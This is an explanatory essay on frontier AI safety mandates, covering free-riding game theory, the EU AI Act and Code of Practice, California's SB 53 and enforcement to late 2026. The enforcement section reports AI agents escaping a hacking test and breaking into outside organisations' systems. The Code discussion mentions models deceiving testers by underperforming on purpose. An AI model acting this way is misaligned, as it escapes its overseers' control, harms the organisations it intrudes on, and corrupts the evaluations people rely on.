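# Uniform safety mandates for frontier AI: a remedy for free-riding, or a barrier to rivals?

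## The basic ideas of free-riding, safety mandates and regulatory capture

A uniform safety mandate for frontier AI is a law that places the same minimum safety duties on every company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both contain such duties. Supporters usually argue that a developer that spends money and months on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't, and that a rule binding both reduces that risk. Critics usually object that large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones, and they suspect that the leaders back safety laws to get rid of rivals.

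### Leaders and followers

In early December 2026 the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta close behind, but their order depends on the measure. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. On Arena, where people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon held first place in the third week of November and Fable 5.2 came seventh, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

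Followers are developers that release models after the leaders and can draw on the leaders' published research and experience. They include Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Amazon with its Ergo model. Many followers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days these models lag by looking back to the day when a public proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The gap in cyber skills was six to seven months in October, according to *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In May, Epoch AI put the average gap in general capabilities since January at four months.

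These leads are short on the public record, though Raschka notes that the leaders may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be wider. A month of extra testing would use up about a third of a 93-day lead. Safety testing can therefore cost a leader more than the testers' salaries.

### Safeguards, and who benefits from them

A safeguard is anything a developer does to make its model less likely to cause harm. Much of this work happens before release, when developers test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and have red teams attack it to find its weak points. They train it to refuse harmful requests. They also guard its weights (the trained parameters), because a thief who copied them could remove the refusals. After release, they monitor how people use the model, filter its inputs and outputs,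 and need some way to report and respond to incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, covers all of these practices and describes their limits. Attackers keep finding ways around refusal training, red teams miss things, and there is little evidence so far on how much these practices reduce harm in the real world.

A developer pays for its own safety measures. Testing takes time, filters use extra computing power, and protecting the weights from a capable thief requires heavy spending on hardware, staff and buildings. The developer gets some of the benefit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that companies have ordinary commercial reasons to be careful: customers prefer products that work, accidents hurt reputations, and courts award damages. But a good part of the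 benefit goes to people who are not the developer's customers.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. A car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who bought it. Similarly, when somebody uses an AI system to make a fake intimate image of a real person, the victim is usually not the developer's customer. A company that bears only part of the harm will tend to spend too little on preventing it.

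Safety investment can fall short even when the people it benefits are paying customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that each run a chatbot. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee. A safer model saves the firms money on accidents, but the provider bears the full cost of the safety work and gets only a share of the saving through bargaining. It may therefore spend less than would be best for the industry or the market as a whole. The paper considers only everyday errors, such as toxic replies and bad advice. The shortfall is probably larger for catastrophes, since most of the victims would have no contract with anyone and nothing to bargain with.

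### Three things that go by the name of free-riding

Free-riding means enjoying a benefit that others have paid for without paying a share. Juvshik's *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem* gives the example of a city subway. Everyone in the city gains from having one, but each resident would rather let the others pay, and if nobody pays, the subway isn't built. The problem is worst with public goods, which don't run out as more people use them and are hard to withhold from anyone. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, argues that AI safety is largely such a good. Everyone benefits from safety work, but the developer that does it bears the costs, so each developer has a reason to wait for the others.

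In arguments about AI law the word covers three rather different things, and a mandate does something different to each.

One form of free-riding is the reuse of published safety research. A follower can read how a leader tests for dangerous abilities or trains its models to refuse, and copy the method for much less than it cost to invent. This is mostly good, because copying a safety method doesn't use it up and the public is better off when more developers have it. But a company that can't keep the benefits of its research has less reason to do it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says that safety research has high upfront costs and large spillovers, which lead firms to underfund it. Public funding would address that more directly than a mandate, which if anything gives followers more reason to copy. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety work also makes models more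 capable, so sharing it can spread those capabilities too.

(Distillation is a separate matter. It means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and Tom's Hardware reports a wide belief that Chinese developers have relied on it, which several of them deny. Distillation copies a leader's capabilities, and nothing guarantees that the safeguards come along.)

A developer can also free-ride on the industry's reputation. Buyers can't inspect a neural network for safety, as Askell and colleagues stress, and if they can't tell careful developers from careless ones, they will trust or distrust them all. A careless developer then benefits from trust that others earned. When it has an accident, the careful developers also lose customers and perhaps face harsher laws. Most of the remedy is better information for buyers. If developers have to publish their test results, and somebody can check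 them, buyers can start to tell one company from another.

Safety mandates mainly aim to stop developers from skipping safeguards to save money or time. A developer that skips them can release earlier or charge less, and it still benefits from everyone else's caution. Leaders can be tempted to do this as well as followers, since a company with a three-month lead and a rival closing in has an obvious reason to cut its testing short.

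Skipping safeguards creates a collective action problem, in which all members of a group would do better if they all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 100, and safeguards cost each developer 10. If both use safeguards, each takes half the market and keeps 40. If only one does, the other gets to market sooner and takes 70, leaving 30 for its rival. But unsafe models cause accidents, so suppose also that each developer that skips safeguards causes expected losses of 15 for itself and another 15 for its rival, through lost trust.

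| | Rival uses safeguards | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer uses safeguards | 40 | 5 |
| Developer skips them | 55 | 20 |

The figures show what the developer keeps and leave out harm to the public. A developer keeps more by skipping the safety work, whether its rival is careful (55 rather than 40) or careless (20 rather than 5). If both skip it, each keeps 20, when each could have kept 40 had both been careful. A penalty would make skipping the worse choice in both cases if the expected penalty, meaning its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it, were more than 15.

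This result depends on the 70. If getting to market early won the skipper less than 55, it would gain nothing by skipping. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes at least a moderate advantage for whoever comes first, and that some research suggests latecomers often do better. The assumption is common, though. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) counts competitive underinvestment in safety among the familiar mechanisms in models of AI racing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a firm which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious ones. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern about a late-stage race that leaves no time for adequate precautions. These are theories and stated concerns, and they don't measure how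 often a developer has dropped a safeguard because of a rival.

### What a safety floor is

Drug companies also gain from moving quickly, but they generally don't race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised minimum safety standards. A safety floor is an attempt to do the same for AI by statute, through a minimum set of legal safety duties that binds every developer in a class. "Uniform" means uniform within that class, so the effect of a mandate depends heavily on how the law defines the class, for example by a threshold of computing power or revenue.

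The duties in a floor, such as testing a model before release, are ex ante rules, which apply before any harm occurs. Liability applies afterwards, when someone who has been harmed sues and a court can make the developer pay. The prospect of paying influences developers beforehand, but it leaves them to decide what care to take. Both approaches need information that is hard to get. A regulator who can't judge how risky a model is may set the rules too strict or too lax. A court may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice when the developer, the maker of an application and the user all contributed to it.

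Ex ante rules can impose disclosure duties or substantive duties. A disclosure duty requires a developer to give the public or a regulator certain information, such as its test results or the details of a serious incident. A substantive duty requires a safeguard or a level of safety, such as a security standard for the model's weights or a ban on release until the measured risk falls below a set threshold. The difference is large in practice, because a developer could satisfy a pure disclosure duty by truthfully reporting that it does very little to make its models safe.

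Several developers have written safety frameworks, documents that state the risks they test for, the thresholds at which they act and the safeguards they then apply. A legislature can require a developer to write such a document and hold the developer to it without dictating its contents. Whether that stops developers from skipping safeguards depends on how much they promise, and on whether customers, investors or courts punish a weak promise.

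### Capture, and gaining from a rival's costs

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the law or agency that regulates it away from the public interest and toward the industry's own interests. Capture can make rules laxer, as when an agency is lenient with the firms it oversees, but it can also make them stricter, as when established firms want requirements that newcomers can't meet.

Raising rivals' costs means gaining from a measure that costs competitors more than it costs oneself. If compliance costs every developer five million dollars a year, a company with billions in revenue can easily absorb the expense, but a start-up may have to close. Tsoy applies the standard model of competition to the firms that buy AI. In that model, a firm's profit rises as its competitors' costs rise, and it rises faster when their products are more alike.

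A safety law can both reduce free-riding and shield large companies from competition. A rule that stops developers from skipping tests may protect the public, and if it also drives out a few small competitors, the large companies that lobbied for it may make more money.

Supporters' motives are also a poor guide to whether a rule is good. Askell and colleagues, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, argued that well-designed regulation could correct underinvestment in safety, and their affiliation makes that argument no better or worse. They mention that Microsoft called for a law requiring companies to reduce the risks of facial recognition. A company might make that request to escape a race it disliked, or because it expected to bear the cost more easily than its competitors. More useful questions are how much a rule improves safety, how much it reduces competition, and whether a version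 that was easier on small firms would improve safety as much.

There are four positions on these questions. Supporters of a binding minimum standard emphasize a collective action problem. They argue that many developers would rather be careful but would fall behind if they did so alone, so they need a law that holds everyone to it. Some critics accuse the leading companies of raising rivals' costs, and argue that compliance falls hardest on the firms least able to bear it. Other critics agree that the companies have shaped the rules, but think they weakened them until they required little more than the leaders were already doing. The fourth camp prefers liability, which would make developers pay for the harm they cause and let each one find the cheapest way to avoid it. This works only if developers can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little evidence that the major ones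 couldn't, though Askell and colleagues warn that a large enough disaster could exceed what any company or insurer can cover.

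## What the EU, California and other frontier AI rules require, and of whom

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. The binding duties are in the AI Act and apply whether or not a developer signs the Code. Article 53 covers every provider of a general-purpose model, and Article 55 adds safety duties for providers of the most capable models.

### The binding duties in the EU

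Article 53 of the EU AI Act mostly requires paperwork, which a developer could complete and still release a dangerous model. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

Article 55 is closer to a minimum safety standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the text, which requires a provider to test its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity. These duties go beyond disclosure, but the wording is very general, and the article doesn't define how much mitigation is enough.

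These extra duties apply only to models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter weren't happy with that threshold. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the extra duties, and warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, add criteria based on capabilities, or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption. As training runs grow, the EU's rule could therefore extend from the leading developers to many others without a new vote.

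The Commission has also published guidelines on how it interprets these provisions. According to its *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A developer can use the Code to show that it meets its duties under Articles 53 and 55. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and later confirmed that it was adequate for this purpose. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The Commission's list of 21 signatories includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta,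 Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai aren't on the list.

### The Code's safety chapter, step by step

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns the general wording of Article 55 of the EU AI Act into a procedure and sets out ten commitments. The Code also states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a signatory could follow it and still be in breach of the Act.

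The procedure starts with a safety framework, in which the developer must describe when it will test its models, what levels of risk it recognises, what safeguards it will need at each level, and when it expects its models to reach the next level. It must approve this framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year after release, it must check whether the framework is still good enough and whether it has followed the framework.

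Next, the developer identifies the risks. Four are compulsory for every model in the class:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The developer must also look for others, such as risks to infrastructure or fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each could come about.

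The developer then analyses each risk by testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must bring out at least as much of the model's ability as a relevant attacker could, and the developer must minimise the chance that the model deceives its testers, for example by performing badly on purpose. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days (about four weeks) appropriate for most tests, though a developer may be able to do other work at the same time. The resulting estimate can be a range of percentages or a single word like "moderate".

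The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it sets itself. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. It must explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin in case tests are wrong or safeguards fail. If the risk isn't acceptable by those criteria, the developer may not proceed until it is, and may have to withhold the model, restrict access to it or recall it.

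The Code bans developers from releasing a model that is too dangerous, but each developer decides what level of risk is too high. The developer must justify its choice to the AI Office in a report on the model. Two developers that accept different levels of risk could still both comply.

The Code is similarly flexible about safeguards. It requires them to be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough to withstand attempts to get around them, and gives examples such as filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask and opening access in stages. It is more specific about security. A developer has to guard against attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million, and the Code lists measures such as encryption, multi-factor login and background checks. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the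 same objective.

The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. This exemption matters for followers, and it covers more models as open-weight models improve.

Besides running its own tests, the developer must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. One is the "similarly safe or safer" clause, discussed below. The other applies if the developer searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, it must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules,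 and it normally can't delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

A developer must give the AI Office its model report by the time of release, although the Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the developer supplies an interim report. The developer generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. The public may see much less, because the developer has to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information.

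The Code also sets deadlines for the Act's duty to report serious incidents. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These periods run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer then provides updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

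Small and medium-sized firms can put less detail in their model reports and make one board member responsible for overseeing risk, where a larger company would normally have a committee. They can ask the AI Office for help with finding and supporting external evaluators. The Act also allows exemptions from some reporting. But a small firm with a model in this class still has to test it and apply safeguards.

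### The "similarly safe or safer" clause

A developer that has tested one model thoroughly may not need to repeat all the work for a similar or weaker one. The Code lets the developer compare the new model with a "safe reference model".

The reference model must meet three conditions. First, either it was on the market before the Code appeared, or its developer has put it through the full risk process, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report. Second, the developer making the comparison must know enough about the reference model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. Third, there must be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

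The new model must then pass a comparison for the risk in question. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must all be equal or lower, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially raise the risk. No known difference, including in safeguards, may make it materially riskier.

If the model passes, the developer can skip the external evaluation before release and doesn't have to give independent evaluators access to the model afterwards. If the model passes for every identified risk, the developer also doesn't have to update its report every six months or publish a summary of it. The developer must still do its own testing, apply appropriate safeguards and send the AI Office a report justifying the comparison.

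Safety work is easiest to reuse within a developer's own model family. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. If Anthropic can show that Opus, the most capable of the three, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it can rely on its Opus work for Sonnet too.

Whether a follower could do the same with a rival's model depends on how much it can find out about that model. Under the Code, a developer is presumed to know enough about its own models, and about any other model for which it has all the information, including the parameters, that it would need to run the full risk process itself. A follower doesn't have the parameters of a closed model such as Claude or GPT, and usually can't see the details of its safeguards. The Code still lets the follower try to show in some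 other way that it knows enough, but it must then allow a wide safety margin for what it doesn't know, and the argument would be difficult to make.

A rival's open-weight model is more plausible because its parameters are public. The follower would still need everything else that the risk process requires. Unless the rival's model predates the Code, published in July 2025, the follower would also need to know that the AI Office had received a report on it. Older models avoid this last requirement, but they are so weak by the standards of late 2026 that few competitive models would score as low.

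A follower that managed it would be free-riding on someone else's tests, which may be fine, because repeating a test on a nearly identical model adds little. It couldn't use the clause to drop safeguards, since a known difference that materially raised the risk would disqualify its model. Relying on a rival is also somewhat risky, because if new evidence shows that the reference model wasn't safe, the follower has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

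### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on a smaller group. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. A large frontier developer must also have had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Epoch AI's estimates put some released models above 10^26 operations, though some commentators have written that no existing model reaches that level.

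Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from using its own models internally.

SB 53 doesn't require particular safeguards, such as a level of risk at which a developer must stop, a minimum test or a security standard. A developer that promises little in its framework can easily comply. It can also change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But it can't legally break the promises in its framework or make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage,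 in a single incident of certain kinds.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report is mostly a basic product description, with the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them, though it doesn't have to involve outsiders. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

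All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. It covers theft of model weights or loss of control over a model only when someone dies or is injured. It also covers cases where a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

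The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A frontier developer can't prevent or punish their reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and give monthly updates to the person who raised one. These protections may matter a good deal in practice, because outsiders usually can't tell whether a company is following its own framework.

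The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. It applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law but doesn't face the penalty. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of that revenue.

### New York, Illinois and newer measures

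New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to SB 53, with the same thresholds and reliance on a published framework. It has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and the penalty for a repeated violation can reach $3 million.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Audits could fill a gap in California's SB 53, under which the company itself reports whether it has kept to its framework.

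In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. SB 813 would originally have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and certification would also have helped developers in court. AB 1405 began as a plan for a state register of AI auditors. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would sort its duties into tiers, but it has not become law.

The table compares the three laws that already have settled thresholds, duties and penalties. The AI Act and SB 53 each divide developers into two classes.

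| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | Same as Article 53 |
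| SB 53, all frontier developers | Above 10^26 operations | Basic transparency report, incident reports in 15 days or 24 hours, whistleblower protection | None in the penalty clause | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53, large frontier developers | Above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The same, plus a published framework they must follow, and risk summaries | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
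| RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Published framework, incident reports in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | In force from 1 January 2027 |

For a large company, EU penalties can be much higher than California's. A developer with a global turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation, regardless of the company's size.

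### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission couldn't enforce the EU duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff at the end of July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A year earlier, the drafters of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

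The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. He describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

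By then, the Commission had serious incidents to ask about. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* recounts.

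It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore think it doesn't apply. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. If the Act doesn't apply, a developer could cause real damage before release without breaching it. Signatories of the voluntary Code have at least committed to managing risk during development as well.

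On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

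Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained the new questions to journalists in Lisbon. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. That is a problem for any rule whose reporting deadline starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident.

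Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that investigations were possible. As of mid-October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, calls on the Commission to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories also want the EU to be able to verify what developers report, because the most demanding duties depend on the developers' own declarations.

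California's enforcement is harder to follow. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027. The Hugging Face break-in may not have been reportable in California. An intrusion that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage would count only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. That deception would have to occur outside a test meant to provoke it and materially increase catastrophic risk. Under the EU's Code, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable within five days even if nobody is hurt.

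## The case that a binding floor removes the reward for skipping safeguards

Some companies subject to these laws have asked for more of them, arguing that if the law required everyone to do the safety work, nobody could get ahead by skipping it.

### The argument in its supporters' own terms

Askell and colleagues describe how the collective action problem builds in a race. A company that cuts its safety work moves faster, which improves its chances of winning and worsens everyone else's, so the others have a reason to cut theirs too. In the worst case, they cut so much that even winning is barely worthwhile.

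A price war is similar, since each company cuts its prices because the others might, and they all earn less. But customers gain from a price war, and antitrust law exists to protect that kind of competition. A race to cut safety can hurt both the companies and the public. The pressure to cut safety is probably strongest when the leaders are close together, because a company that is far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

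Askell and colleagues mostly proposed cooperation within the industry, and didn't conclude that a law was the obvious answer. They worried that regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, that companies could move abroad, and that bad rules could increase the danger.

Anthropic (2025) argued for a law more directly when it endorsed California's SB 53. It warned that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete, and said that compulsory disclosure would create "a level playing field". Anthropic also said that it and many other frontier companies already followed the practices in the bill. So it expected the law mainly to stop companies from backsliding, not to make the leaders do much that was new.

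A year later, Anthropic's chief executive called for more than disclosure in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) argued that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and that developers must slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. In a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes, he said regulating all US frontier companies would work best because it also covers those that won't cooperate voluntarily.

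In November he followed this with five principles for legislation. According to a hostile summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the plan would let the government block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk was unacceptable. That would be a substantive floor, much stricter than SB 53.

OpenAI's case relies less on competition. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls for mandatory national rules that would apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. He argues that AI is advancing faster than the institutions that govern it and that frontier developers largely set their own rules. He doesn't argue that careful companies lose business to careless ones. OpenAI came closer to that argument in its June blueprint for a federal law. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New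 Policy Blueprint*, the company said it expected AI that speeds up AI development to increase competitive pressure on developers and nations.

### Two developers and a fine

This example again has two competing developers, and its numbers are invented. Each developer earns 100 before safety costs, and safeguards cost 10. If only one developer skips them, it takes 20 of its rival's earnings. Each developer that skips them also causes accidents, with an expected loss of 15 to itself and 15 to its rival. Each cell shows what the developer keeps, followed by what its rival keeps.

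| | Rival uses safeguards | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer uses safeguards | 90, 90 | 55, 105 |
| Developer skips them | 105, 55 | 70, 70 |

Skipping safeguards gains the developer 15 whatever its rival does. It saves 10 on safeguards and is 20 better off in the competition for customers, but loses 15 through its own accidents. It doesn't count the 15 that those accidents cost the rival. A developer that thinks accidents are unlikely, and expects to lose only 5, would see a gain of 25, so the company that worries least about the risks has the strongest reason to skip safeguards.

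Askell and colleagues list trust between companies among the things that make cooperation more likely, but trust alone doesn't help here. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is careful. The developer can expect 90*p* + 55(1 − *p*) if it uses safeguards and 105*p* + 70(1 − *p*) if it skips them. The second figure is always 15 higher, even if the developer is certain that its rival will be careful, so something has to change the payoffs to make safeguards the better choice.

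A fine can do this if its expected cost is more than 15. A fine of 100 works if the authorities catch more than 15% of breaches, while a fine of 20 requires them to catch more than 75%. Both developers would then use safeguards and keep 90 each, instead of the 70 they would have kept without the law. So a company that cared only about profit could sincerely ask for a law that binds itself.

A law might be unnecessary, however, because developers compete over many releases. Suppose each developer uses safeguards until the other skips them, and then skips them forever. A developer that skips them first gains 15 once but loses 20 in every later round, because each then gets 70 instead of 90. It would keep using safeguards if it valued each round at more than about 43% of the round before. But each developer must be able to tell when its rival skips safeguards, and its only way to retaliate is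 to release unsafe models itself. Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round, with little time to retaliate.

### What a floor has to get right

A law can reverse the choice in the example only if it meets four conditions. It must cover the safeguard that a developer would otherwise skip, breaches must be detectable, the expected penalty must exceed the gain from skipping, and the law must bind every rival that could take a careful developer's customers. Laws that mainly require disclosure only partly meet these conditions.

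SB 53 punishes broken promises, so a developer that never promised to run a test can skip it without penalty. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and use another "for real". Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has better coverage because its duties don't depend on what a developer has promised, but they are loosely worded.

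Disclosure helps more with detection, since outsiders can compare what a company does with what it said it would do, though they often can't see what it does. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. Evaluators who work inside the company would help, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic has begun to let such evaluators in, but according to thezvi, companies are not giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property.

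The penalties also look small. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a page by a California State Assembly committee. Even the smallest company that can face this penalty takes in $1 million in less than a day. If breaking a promise let it release a model a week earlier, the fine probably wouldn't stop it even if the Attorney General was certain to find out, though the bad publicity might.

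If the 100 in the example is a year's turnover, the EU's maximum fine of 3% comes to 3, far below the gain of 15. A real developer may gain much less by skipping a safeguard. If it gained 1% of its turnover, the maximum fine would be enough to deter it as long as the Commission caught more than one breach in three. The Commission can also keep a model off the European market, which is probably the bigger threat to a company with many European customers.

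Now suppose the law binds only one of the two developers, perhaps because the other is abroad. The unbound developer skips its safeguards and keeps 105. The bound developer uses them and keeps 55, compared with the 70 it would have kept with no law. The public is still safer, because one developer is causing accidents instead of two. But the bound developer pays for everyone's safety and also loses customers, which is the outcome that supporters of a uniform rule want to prevent.

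### Why supporters don't trust voluntary promises

If both developers prefer 90 to 70, they could agree to be careful, but US antitrust law makes some of these agreements risky. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a joint commitment to slow down could look like an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection.

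A company can still make promises on its own, but it must be willing to fall behind competitors to keep them. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SB 53 was already in force, but it lets developers weaken their frameworks if they publish and explain the changes.

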